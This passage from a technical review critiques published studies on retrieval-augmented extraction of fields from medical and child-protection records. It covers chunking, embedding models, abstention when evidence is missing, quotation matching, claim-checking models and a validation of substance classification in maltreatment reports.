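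All the records in these experiments are medical. Child protection files differ in ways that could matter, such as covering several people and having fewer standard terms to search for. The most recent models tested are GPT 5.3 and Gemma 4, and neither is among the strongest of late 2026. With Gemma 4, good search scored about one point higher than the full record, even though some of the full records were missing their oldest documents. GPT 5.3 did better with the chart in one prompt than as a searching agent on two of the four tasks, and about equally well on a third. Newer models may well reduce the advantage of search further on files that fit into their context windows, which would leave cost as the main reason to search those files.

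## Experiments that change one part of the pipeline

In the Munich study of myeloma records, the search that matched the full record rewrote the queries, added keywords and reranked the results, so its 4.6-point lead over the plain embedding search could have come from any of these changes. Other researchers have changed one part of a pipeline at a time, which makes the source of a gain easier to identify. Several of these experiments use reference retrieval, so they are better evidence about interpreting a note than about finding a passage in a long file.

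### Four settings in an aged-care study

Vithanage, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, varied four RAG settings on nursing notes from 40 aged-care homes in New South Wales, Australia. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024 that they could run on local servers, to list the signs of frailty in 100 test notes, the risk factors for malnutrition in 300, and the symptoms of agitation in 200 notes on dementia.

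For each note, the pipeline searched a reference file whose entries pair a definition or phrase with its label. For example, one entry describes difficulty with walking, stairs and uneven ground, and has the label "Mobility problems".

| Setting | Values compared | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference entries retrieved | 1 to 20 | Up 10% to 23% from one entry to five, no significant gain after that |
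| Embedding model | Six models | 88% to 94%, differences not significant |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 1 to 5 | No significant difference, three slightly ahead |
| Software library | LangChain or LlamaIndex | Lower with LlamaIndex, by 47% with three examples and by 12% with none or five |

The gain from retrieving five entries is the most believable result, because it appears in all three tasks and has a simple explanation. One entry usually defines one label, and a note can need several labels. If a nurse writes that a resident struggles both to walk and to get out of bed, the model needs the entries for "Mobility problems" and "Transfer problems", but a search that returns one entry can supply only one of them. Vithanage and colleagues give a different reason, that extra entries make up for ranking mistakes, and both explanations may be true.

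They attribute the plateau after five entries to the "lost in the middle" effect, but that seems unlikely here. Scores levelled off rather than fell, and twenty entries as short as the published samples would total only about 500 words. A small, hand-made file probably has little useful left to retrieve after five entries. In a case file, the right number depends on how many passages a field needs, and it need not be five.

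Vithanage and colleagues recommend bge-m3, a general-purpose embedding model, in their conclusion, although MedCPT, a model for searching medical literature, had the highest F1 (97.0%, against 95.0% for bge-m3). They also ran a second version of the pipeline with keyword search and expanded queries. All four scores for bge-m3 match to the hundredth of a point across the two versions, which suggests a copying error.

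The margins around the scores also look wrong. They run from 0.01% to 0.07%, which would make the gap of nearly six points in accuracy between the best and worst models clearly significant. The margins are more likely proportions, so that 0.03 means three points. In that case the study gives no good reason to prefer either model.

Changing the software library had the largest effect in the study, but this result is also the least reliable. Vithanage and colleagues attribute the effect to differences in how the libraries split text, retrieve it and assemble the prompt. Switching libraries changed all three at once, and the researchers left each library's chunk size at its default, so the experiment can't isolate a cause. They suspect that LlamaIndex splits clinical narratives in bad places, but the text being split is the reference file, whose sample entries are only one or two sentences long.

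With LangChain, accuracy was about 94% with three examples and not significantly different with five. The reported drops therefore put LlamaIndex at about 50% with three examples and about 82% with five. Both LlamaIndex runs used the same splitting, so splitting cannot explain a gain of some 30 points from two more examples. A fault in the three-example run is more likely.

The same group's earlier work is also evidence against LlamaIndex being weak in general. In *Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, Vithanage, Deng and colleagues (2025) used that library and found that adding retrieval raised accuracy by 19% when the prompt included two or three examples. Without examples, retrieval made no significant difference.

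The high scores may be inflated, because Vithanage and colleagues do not report keeping the test notes out of the reference files. They built the frailty file from their annotated notes and took the other two from earlier studies of the same data. If a file contains a test note's wording beside the correct label, the search will tend to rank that entry first, and the model only has to copy the label.

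How much leakage could inflate the scores depends on the size of the file. In the 2025 study, the agitation file held 83 notes and the malnutrition file 37, the same as the number of labels in each task. Even if all 83 came from the test set, they would make up at most 42% of the 200 agitation notes that the 2026 study tested. If the newer file is about as small, leakage could therefore inflate an F1 of 97% but not account for all of it.

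### Embedding models trained on medical text

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, two embedding models trained on medical text, did worse than Vithanage and colleagues expected. Both also underperformed in Mikkelsen's *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026), doing worse than general-purpose models on three collections of 500 documents each. The two models gave different documents very similar embeddings, with an average cosine similarity above 0.90, so a search has little basis for ranking them.

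BioBERT and ClinicalBERT were trained on medical language, but not to match questions to passages. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, trained a model to do this at University Hospital Essen. They split 400,000 German documents into chunks of at most 450 characters and had a language model write five questions about each chunk. After filtering, they had 11 million pairs, each containing a question and the chunk that should answer it. They used 80% of the pairs to fine-tune (further train) multilingual-e5-large, a general-purpose embedding model.

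They then compared the original and fine-tuned models on searches of very different sizes. In the table, contextual recall is a language model's estimate of how much of the correct answer the retrieved passages contain.

| What the program searches | Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173,933 chunks from 26,358 patients | Mean average precision | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 890 chunks from 280 documents | Contextual recall, top 3 | 0.774 | 0.860 |
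| One patient's chunks, typically fewer than 30 | Contextual recall, top 3 | 0.927 | 0.938 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score on the largest search but hardly changed it when the search covered only one patient's records. In the single-patient test, the similarity of the final answers to the reference answers rose only from 0.778 to 0.781, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. With so few chunks to choose from, the original model already found most of the relevant ones.

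With 300 chunks, the invented family file falls between the second and third rows. But the second row is a poor guide to such a file because the competing chunks in that row came from other patients. A model can learn to tell one patient's knee operation from another's heart operation without getting better at telling a report of violence from the withdrawal of that report.

A physician checked 200 of the training pairs and found faults in 24% of them: 36 had questions that the chunk could not answer, and 12 had factual or medical errors. The model still improved, so fine-tuning seems to tolerate a good deal of noise. But the same language model wrote the training and test questions, which may favour an embedding model that has learned its style. Every test question also had an answer in the documents, so the experiment did not measure what happens when the documents contain no answer.

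Arzideh and colleagues trained another version on documents in which software had replaced names and other identifying details. It scored 0.25 on the largest search, almost as high as the version trained on the real text. The researchers have published it, so other German-speaking hospitals can use it without needing 11 million questions of their own.

A good result at one institution may not carry over to another. Mikkelsen measured how much of the variation in search quality came from each factor across 288 combinations. The embedding model accounted for 41%, the document collection for 25%, and the query style (keywords or sentences) for 19%. The models also ranked differently from one collection to the next. Mikkelsen took the queries from the documents, so the scores are probably higher than a caseworker's questions would produce, especially for keyword search.

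### Where to cut the text

Chunking accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in Mikkelsen's experiment, but the documents were short, with a median length of about 400 tokens. In two of the three collections, the method that splits at section headings made only one cut in 1,000 documents. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much chunking matters for a file of 120,000 tokens.

*Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ahuja, Kacprowski and Shiasi Sardoabi, 2026) reports larger effects, but on single sentences from published papers. Three of its four tasks were to extract relations, such as a drug inhibiting a protein, and the fourth was to decide whether a sentence described a harmful drug reaction. The standard method cut each sentence into pieces of five words, which can separate a drug from its effect. The new method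 keeps names whole, looks for words such as "inhibits" that signal a relation, and uses a ranked list to choose between relations when a sentence contains several.

| Dataset | F1, five-word pieces | F1, semantic chunks |
|---|---|---|
| GM-CIHT, general medical relations | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| DDI, drug interactions | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| ChemProt, chemicals and proteins | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| ADE, harmful drug reactions | 88.8 | 87.3 |

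The 8.4-point gain on GM-CIHT is less impressive than it looks. The researchers developed their method on that dataset, and the ranked list alone, which puts "treats" first and so suits a dataset about treatments, contributed 3.9 points. Keeping names whole, the part most likely to help elsewhere, added 1.9 points. The standard method also scored 7 points lower in their tests than its own developers had reported. When the prompt contained three labelled examples instead of one, the new method's lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.1.

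Two studies used chunks closer to the size a record search would need. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. The best method used embeddings to decide where to split the text and gave each chunk a short heading. Its recall was 0.88 and its precision 0.50, and half of its answers were fully accurate. Splitting at a fixed length did worst. Thirty questions are too few to rank the methods reliably, and the pipeline searched reference texts, which are more orderly than caseworkers' notes.

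*Memory Tax* (2026) tested four chunking methods on long chat histories, which resemble case files in that facts are scattered across dated entries. On one set of questions, with the larger of two answering models, three methods scored between 76.6% and 77.6%, while the fourth, which cuts the text as it arrives, scored 69.4%. With the smaller model, the fourth method trailed the others by only 2 to 3 points.

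Small chunks can also lose information before the search begins. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the pipeline filtered out some chunks before indexing. This removed or broke up the answers to 23 of 500 questions with a chunk size of 80, but only 3 with a chunk size of 140. Across these studies, several reasonable ways of splitting the text gave similar results, and the large losses came from methods that break up the evidence.

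### Labelled examples and shorter schemas

In the aged-care experiments, every prompt contained the same hand-picked examples. In MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026, a competition to fill in a schema of 193 fields from nurses' spoken observations, two teams instead retrieved examples similar to each new transcript. The transcripts were synthetic and averaged 192 words, so the model could easily read each one whole. The hard part was choosing the right fields and writing the values in the permitted form.

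Karim and Uzuner varied whether the model received retrieved examples and whether it received all 193 fields or a shortlist that a program picked for each transcript. The program chose fields whose names resembled the transcript's wording, then added common ones such as vital signs.

| Fields in the prompt | Retrieved examples | Llama 4 Scout, F1 | GPT-5.2, F1 | GPT-5.2, precision | GPT-5.2, recall |
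|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 193 | No | 61.3 | 77.3 | 82.0 | 73.2 |
| Shortlist | No | 68.9 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 83.6 |
| All 193 | Yes | 72.5 | 80.3 | 78.6 | 82.0 |
| Shortlist | Yes | 73.2 | 77.4 | 81.7 | 73.5 |

Retrieved examples raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 11.2 points and GPT-5.2's by 3.0 when the prompt listed every field. The shortlist alone helped Llama 4 Scout, the weaker model, a good deal, but it added only 0.7 points when the prompt also had examples. It lowered GPT-5.2's score with or without examples.

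Karim and Uzuner think that the stronger model treated the shortlist as a checklist and filled in fields on weak evidence, which would raise recall and lower precision. That fits the results without examples, but with examples the shortlist had the opposite effect and cut recall by 8.5 points, which their explanation doesn't account for. As with any search, a shortlist can also miss something relevant, and the model cannot fill in a field that the program has left off.

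Some of the errors came from formatting. The reference answers wrote some field numbers with a leading zero, such as 03, while the system wrote 3, and the scoring program counted the two as different fields. This mismatch accounts for 159 of the 608 false alarms and 147 of the 485 misses in the best run. If all 147 misses were otherwise correct, matching the formats would raise the F1 from 80.4% to about 86%, a bigger change than the team got from most of its design choices.

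Some of the remaining errors come from unwritten rules about when to use a field. The system filled in "Secondary diagnosis" 61 times, but the reference answers used it only 3 times. Karim and Uzuner suggest that the model often found relevant information but put it in fields that the annotators reserved for narrower cases. A model would probably make similar errors at an agency with its own coding habits, even if it read every note correctly.

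Hwang and Kwak (2026), in *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, split each transcript into segments. For each segment, they retrieved similar labelled examples and the ten most relevant fields, each with a short description in plain words. In a comparison using GPT-5-mini, F1 on the development data was 0.739 with examples alone. Adding the ten fields raised it to 0.829, mostly because recall rose from 0.694 to 0.847.

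Other changes made much less difference. On the test data, going from three examples to ten raised F1 from 0.773 to 0.779. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.1 to write the answers raised it to 0.795, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.794. On the development data, searching with three different medical models gave scores between 0.823 and 0.833. Hwang and Kwak compared a short list of fields with no list, while Karim and Uzuner compared a short list with the full one. The two results are compatible if a model needs to be given the permitted fields and a strong model can handle all of them at once.

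Labelled examples can also replace some training. In the 2025 aged-care study, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on roughly 3,000 labelled notes did slightly better than the same model given examples and a small reference file, but the difference was not significant. For an agency with a few dozen labelled notes and no machine-learning staff, retrieval is the easier way to start.

### Which settings mattered in more than one study

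Combining searches and reranking the results has the broadest support. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six search methods on Australian aged-care notes, 208 for agitation and 208 for malnutrition. Reranking and combined searches did significantly better than keyword or embedding search alone on both tasks.

*Memory Tax* compared search methods on chat histories, using the same questions as in the chunking test and the larger model. Combined search with reranking scored 77.6%, embedding search alone 72.6% and keyword search alone 68.2%. Using an embedding model one thirtieth of the size in the combined search lowered the score by only 3 points. On another of the paper's question sets, embedding search alone scored half a point higher than the combination. Together with the Munich study, these results cover nursing notes, conversations and long hospital records.

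Retrieving more than one or two passages also helped in several studies, but the best number varied. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, answers were best with three chunks. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) tested systems that store and search past medical conversations. LightMem did better when it retrieved ten items instead of two, but got worse at twenty. Letta gained little from extra items because it always keeps key facts in the prompt. The number of passages that worked for the aged-care reference file, five, is therefore a starting value to test.

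Several other findings come from a single dataset. The 47% drop from switching libraries appeared only with three examples, and the best embedding model varied by collection. The ranked list of relations suited one set of sentences about treatments, and shortlists of fields helped one model but hurt another.

An agency can check such choices on its own files, but a small test will only detect large effects. If a pipeline is right on 90% of 200 hand-checked files, the standard error is about 2 points. A test of that size would probably detect a 9-point loss, like the one Hwang and Kwak found when they left out the fields, but would not reliably detect the one-point differences between their search models.

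## Tests of what models do when the evidence is missing

Even with good search, a model sometimes lacks the passage it needs to fill in a field, because the search missed it or nobody wrote it down. The model should then leave the field open, but Alkhalaf and colleagues (2024), in *Applying generative AI with retrieval augmented generation*, found that it may invent content instead. They gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, records about malnutrition from 40 Australian aged-care homes, with instructions but no labelled examples, and checked its output by hand.

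The model's summaries of residents' nutritional status from 25 notes were 93.25% accurate, and adding retrieval raised this to 99.25%. Its extraction of malnutrition risk factors from 1,399 notes was 90% accurate, and retrieval did not improve this. The model did well when a note stated a detail outright, and it invented details mainly when a note only implied them or did not mention them.

The second task is much closer to filling in fields and was tested on far more notes, so the six-point gain on summaries is weak support for using retrieval in extraction. A later review, *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025), nevertheless lists the study as showing that retrieval improved both tasks. Llama 2 is now several generations old. In the later aged-care experiments with Llama 3.1, retrieval did improve extraction, but only when the prompt also contained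 labelled examples.

An overall accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, invented findings and missed ones. To find out what a model does when evidence is missing, researchers have to separate the questions that the retrieved passages can answer from those they can't.

### Answering anyway

Joren and colleagues used their sufficiency test to study what models do when the evidence is missing. They gave models about 1,450 general-knowledge questions from three public collections, with up to 6,000 tokens of passages per question, and sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In one collection, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

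| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is intended, since a model that has received the answer should stop abstaining. But the models also answered many questions for which the passages were insufficient, often wrongly. Claude abstained more than the other two in these cases and gave fewer correct answers. Gemma 27B, the smallest model, gave wrong answers most often. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text on the subject makes a model more confident.

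With insufficient passages, the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Joren and colleagues think the main reason is knowledge from training, and they also list yes-or-no questions, short lists of options and grading mistakes. Knowledge from training doesn't help with a private family's file, but questions about the file can still be yes-or-no, so a guess can be right by luck and nobody reading the table can tell which answers were lucky.

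These were models from 2024. Singh and Raj (2026), in *Benchmarking Complex Multimodal Document Processing Pipelines*, tested GPT-5 on 800 questions about company filings, contracts, drug labels and research papers. The passages supported 85.5% of the claims it made, but its answers averaged 0.40 for completeness, where 1 is a complete answer. In a table of findings, that pattern would produce more missing values than false ones.

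GPT-5 invented content least often with medium-length passages (9.2%), compared with 28.1% for short passages and 23.8% for very long ones. Two of the four length groups had only 35 and 21 examples, so the pattern may not be reliable. Singh and Raj also found almost no correlation (0.02) between the quality of the search results and the quality of the answer. Search quality probably matters more for case files, because many of their questions asked for a paper's main contribution, which a model can answer from many different passages.

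### Codes that do not exist and codes that do not apply

A model can also have all the facts but lack the rules for turning them into values. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain. The model had to list the codes that German hospitals use to bill for each procedure. The reports averaged about 500 words, so the model could read each one whole. The researchers varied only the reference material supplied with each report.

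| Reference material | Reports coded correctly | Total mistakes | Hallucinated codes | Reports with a hallucinated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 | 37 |
| Official catalogue, 662 pages | 44 | 78 | 51 | 38 |
| Written rules for the common codes | 79 | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| Phrases from 50 other reports, with their codes | 70 | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 14 | 6 | 6 |

(The paper also gives 66 wrongly coded reports for each of the first two rows, which cannot be right if 44 were correct. The other rows add up to 100, so 56 is the likely figure.)

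The catalogue halved the number of hallucinated codes but did not increase the number of correct reports. Lehmann and colleagues think this is because it describes the codes without explaining when to use them. Rules and example phrases, which do explain this, both worked much better.

The choice between rules and examples is less clear. Rules gave more correct reports, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.188). Rules also led to fewer mistakes overall (p = 0.034), while examples led to fewer hallucinated codes (p = 0.057). The researchers made many such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so none of these differences is reliably established. The researchers suggest that rules carry over better to situations that no example covers. This fits the data in one respect, since surgeons had monitored nerve function in 30% of the operations that supplied the phrases but in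 54% of the test operations.

Lehmann and colleagues counted two kinds of hallucination: "nonsense" codes, which do not exist in the catalogue, and "misuse" codes, which exist but do not match what the surgeon did. Across the five conditions, GPT-5 produced 94 nonsense codes and 78 misused codes in 500 answers, or 18.8 and 15.6 per 100 reports. About 31 answers contained the nonsense codes, at three per answer, while the misused codes were spread over about 65 answers.

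Looking up every code in the catalogue would catch all 94 nonsense codes with very little computation, but it would catch none of the 78 misused codes, which affect twice as many answers. Similarly, a schema with a fixed list of permitted values can rule out "maybe" in a yes-or-no field, but it can't detect a "yes" that should have been "no".

The study covers one type of operation at one hospital and used ChatGPT's web interface in August and September 2025. Newer models may hallucinate fewer codes without help. The difference in how easy the two kinds are to detect does not depend on the model.

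### Matching quotations to the file

A quotation check is the free-text equivalent of a catalogue lookup. The prompt requires the model to return each value with a word-for-word quotation and the document it comes from. A program then standardizes spaces, line breaks and capital letters in both texts and searches the document for the quotation. If the quotation isn't there, the program rejects the value or sends it to a person. The check needs no second model and catches every quotation the model made up.

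Some designers allow small differences, since scanned text contains recognition errors. Singh and Raj's program accepts a near match if fewer than three single-character changes would turn one text into the other. This is risky in a case file, where "He is now living with her" and "He is not living with her" differ by one character, as do doses of 2 mg and 20 mg. It is safer to require an exact match and have a person look at the near misses.

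A strict check will also reject sound answers whenever the model paraphrases. Singh and Raj measured whether answers could be traced to their sources, using text matching for the longer answers, and the score was 0.61. A separate test found that the passages supported 85.5% of claims. The two measures differ in other ways too, but paraphrase probably accounts for part of the gap.

### Selecting lines instead of writing

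The pipeline can avoid the matching problem by never letting the model write the evidence. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about clinical guidelines, such as which blood tests a patient with acute kidney injury needs on admission. A model first picks the relevant guideline. The program numbers its lines, the model returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question, and the program prints those lines, so every word in the answer comes from the guideline.

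Ive and colleagues compared prompting a model to select the relevant lines with prompting it to copy out the relevant sentences exactly. On 96 questions about a London hospital's short guidelines, gpt-oss-120b recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers by selecting lines and 83% by copying. Line selection gave longer answers, at 109 words against 45, and only 54% of their words were in the reference answers, compared with 79% for copying. The reference answers were made up of selected guideline lines, which may favour line selection a little.

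Three clinicians also rated the answers against the guidelines without seeing the reference answers. They compared line selection with a prompt that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, with the safety-critical ones labeled.

| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
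| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

One in six answers to the prompt that stressed safety left out something important. Asking for the smallest set probably caused these omissions, and the labels did not make up for them. When a field informs a decision about a child, the line method's errors are preferable, because an extra line takes a few seconds to read.

Line selection's advantage shrank on long documents. On national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini's selections ran to 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. When Ive and colleagues first narrowed those guidelines to about 800 words of likely relevant sections, line selection again recovered the most. A long case file would also need a search step first, and the model could not select any passage that the search missed.

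Another of their methods did best on long documents, but it would be a poor choice for case files. One model drafts an answer from its training alone, and a second finds guideline sentences that support or correct the draft. Models learn a good deal about kidney disease in training, so the draft helps the second model find the relevant passages. A draft about a particular family would be invented, and the second model would then search for sentences to support it.

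All of these methods return text from the guideline, so the study compares what they leave out and what they add. It does not measure how much invention they prevent. Line selection prevents invented evidence by design, but the model still has to infer the field's value, such as "yes", from the lines it picked.

### True quotations that mislead

The invented family file shows where both methods fail. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the partner violence field three times, with a different quotation each time.

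| Quotation | Exact match in the file | What the rest of the file shows |
|---|---|---|
| "her partner locked her out of the house" | No | Nobody wrote this |
| "her partner hit her in the face" | Yes, police report of 18 November | The victim is the mother's sister |
| "her partner pushed her against the kitchen door" | Yes, home visit of 12 March | The mother withdrew this on 9 July |

The check rejects the first quotation and accepts the other two. With line selection, the program would print the same two sentences. In the myeloma study too, many answers did not match the experts' even though citations fully supported them.

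These errors need different checks. To catch a quotation about the wrong person, the pipeline can require the model to return the name of the person in the quotation and a second quotation that establishes it. The prompt would then have to include the police report's cover sheet. To catch a withdrawn statement, the pipeline can limit its extra query for denials and corrections to documents dated after the statement. Both checks can fail, because a file may never name the victim and a withdrawal may be worded in a way that no query anticipates.

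### A second model that checks claims against the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that searches the patient's record again for every claim in a text. The checker splits both the text and all the patient's notes into single statements, and stores those from the notes as a searchable list of facts. For each statement in the text, it retrieves the most relevant facts by keyword and embedding search with reranking. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then marks the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

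A model wrote in a summary that a 77-year-old man was put on a breathing tube because his septic shock was worsening. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes recording that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure, and marked the claim as not supported. A program that only checks quotations could not have found this error, because the summary didn't quote anything.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on two accounts of a hospital stay for each of 100 patients in MIMIC, one written by a doctor and one by a model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The table shows VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' majority label on the model-written accounts, using one of the better settings.

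| Facts retrieved per statement | Agreement on single claims | Agreement on whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 92.1% |

The number of facts retrieved mattered more than any other setting. A checker that reads only five facts will often reject a true claim because the supporting note ranked lower. Limiting the search to the current hospital stay also lowered agreement, from 88.8% to 83.6% for single claims. An agency that adds a checker with the same top-5 search as its extraction pipeline would therefore gain little and might lose correct findings.

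VeriFact's best setting agreed with a majority vote of clinicians on 92.7% of whole sentences, while two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician. But a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes, whereas agreement between two clinicians is lowered by the mistakes of both. If there were two labels and clinicians made mistakes independently, 84.7% agreement would mean that each was right about 92% of the time. By the same calculation, the clinicians' 88.5% agreement on single claims corresponds to about 94%, against VeriFact's 88.8%. VeriFact therefore seems to be about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims. Its score is also the best of 72 combinations of settings, all tested on the same statements.

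Agreement was much lower on the statements a checker is meant to catch. When at least one clinician had marked a statement as not supported, the clinicians agreed with each other only 31% to 34% of the time. That is about the rate expected if they split two to one on nearly every such statement, since one of the three pairs would then agree (33%). Selecting statements by a single dissenting label makes agreement look worse than it is, because it includes labeling mistakes. Even so, the majority label is least reliable for these statements, and so is any estimate of how well VeriFact catches them.

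VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. Chung and colleagues note that a mistake doctors have corrected in a newer note can survive in an older one, and that the system may retrieve it as a fact. In the family's file, the March report would count as support for "yes". The July entry might be among the 50 facts, but "what she told us in the spring did not happen" means little on its own. The police report would be a worse problem. When a sentence in a chart has no subject, Chung and colleagues assume that it is about the patient. That is reasonable in a hospital, but a checker that similarly took "the victim" to be the mother would confirm the error.

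The checker cannot find omissions either, because it examines only the statements that someone has made. The final version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released its data in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with 13,070 statements and verdicts from nine judge models, including the newer Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Other researchers can use the data to test how much the results depend on the judge model.

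### Leaving the field open

The simplest safeguard is to require every answer to include a field set to "yes", "no" or "not documented". The schema check rejects any answer that omits the field.

A model that has this option may not use it correctly. VeriFact's "not addressed" label gives its judge the same option when checking statements, but the judge rarely used it, and never for sentences from the model-written accounts. The doctors' accounts were a harder test because they contained many details from sources outside the available notes. On these, VeriFact tended to choose "not supported" where the clinicians had chosen "not addressed". It agreed with them about 65% of the time with three labels, and 79% after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative ones. The clinicians also found the distinction difficult, agreeing with each other 31% to 51% of the time where at least one of them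 had chosen "not addressed".

This evidence is indirect, because judging a finished statement is a different task from filling in a field. It still suggests that an agency should check separately how well its pipeline distinguishes "no" from "not documented", particularly if it plans to count the two differently.

Joren and colleagues tried to improve abstention by adding a separate step that decides whether to withhold the model's answer. The model answers and estimates the probability that it is right, and a second, smaller model labels whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. A simple statistical formula, fitted to questions with known answers, combines the two to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. The system withholds answers whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold set by the designer. For example, a pipeline that filled in 1,000 fields and got 85% right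 would leave 150 errors in the table. If it withheld the 300 riskiest answers and got 95% of the others right, it would leave 35 errors, and people would have 300 fields to look up.

The measured gains were smaller than in that example. Using the sufficiency label along with the model's own confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points in most cases. The label did not help Gemma 27B on the hardest collection, where the model got 18.4% of questions right. Training a model to say "I don't know" was less successful. After training, Mistral's model abstained more often but gave fewer correct answers, and the trained models still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

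Joren and colleagues decided against withholding every answer that had insufficient passages, because 35% to 62% of those answers were right anyway. Most of those correct guesses would not occur with a case file, so the strict rule would discard far fewer correct answers there. It would not have helped the family, though, because their five passages appear to settle the question and would probably pass a sufficiency test. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the share of fields answered, so that an agency can choose its own threshold from a hand-checked sample.

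The agency can also test whether the pipeline makes up answers. It takes files in which people have found the one passage that settles a field, deletes that passage and runs the pipeline again. The right answer is now "not documented", and anything else is a guess. If the pipeline answers "not documented" for all of 100 such files, its true rate of guessing is probably below about 3%. The test should include files where the deleted passage denied the finding as well as files where it reported the finding, because a model that answers "no" by default will look correct on the denials unless someone checks that the answer is exactly "not documented".

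## Validation studies on child welfare records

Nearly all experiments with retrieval-augmented generation so far have used medical records. Researchers have also tested language models on child protection files, but they usually gave the model a single whole note or report, with no search step. The results depend heavily on what the model is asked to find. One small model identified the common drugs in investigation reports with very few false positives, while another often could not tell whether a caseworker's note related to a family's goals.

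### Naming a substance

Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, tested gpt-oss-20b, one of the open models in the Munich comparison, on reports of child maltreatment investigations in one Midwestern US state from 2013 to 2024. Child welfare databases usually record substance use as a single yes or no, if at all, so an agency can't use them to see when use shifted from opioids to stimulants.

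The pipeline had no search step. It used one prompt to pick out the reports that described a substance problem, and a second to identify which of seven categories from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, appeared in each of those reports. The second prompt required exact quotations as evidence. A human reviewer then checked about 100 flagged reports per category.

| Category | Flagged reports that were right | Quotations that were relevant |
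|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 100% | 99.3% |
| Opioids | 100% | 98.1% |
| Cannabis | 99% | 98.9% |
| Stimulants | 99% | 94.6% |
| Sedatives | 92% | 92.8% |
| Hallucinogens | 56% | 75.5% |
| Inhalants | 35% | 58.6% |

Perron and colleagues trace the poor results in the last two rows to ambiguous words. "Gas", "spray" and "paint" often appear in descriptions of ordinary homes. In one report, the model took tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs" as a sign of inhalants, although the drugs were cocaine and heroin. In another, it interpreted acid as LSD, although someone had used the acid to break down crack cocaine. Both categories are also rare, so a modest number of such mistakes is enough to outnumber the true cases.

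The paper gives kappas of 0.94 to 1.00 for the five common categories, but they add little to the precision figures. Perron and colleagues calculated them by comparing the flagged reports with 200 in which the model had found no substance problem or had named no particular substance. Those 200 could not include a report in which the model identified heroin but missed the father's drinking. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often the model misses a substance.

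Their repeat test offers a clue. They put about 15,000 reports through the pipeline twice, and the two runs agreed on 99.1% of them about whether there was a substance problem. Agreement was 97.1% for alcohol and cannabis, 95.1% for opioids and 92.1% for stimulants. (The abstract presents 92.1% to 99.1% as the range for all seven categories, but the results cover only these four substances and the yes-or-no question.)

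These percentages include thousands of reports in which neither run found the substance. Of the 2,131 reports that at least one run flagged for stimulants, both runs flagged only 1,647, or 77%. If nearly all the flags are right, as the reviewer found, most of the other 484 are real cases that one run missed. A single run probably finds about 90% of stimulant cases at best. Running the model twice and keeping every flag would find some of the cases a single run misses, at little cost.

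The definitions also made the task easier. Any clear mention of a substance counted, including mentions of treatment and recovery, so a mother who has been stable on methadone for years would be labeled "opioid: present". The prompt had no rule for sentences such as "parent denies any alcohol use". Counting parents with a current opioid problem needs a separate field, which this study didn't test.

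The prompt asked for exact quotations, but 7.2% of the quotations returned did not match the report word for word. Perron and colleagues describe these as faithful rewordings.

### Fields with less fixed wording

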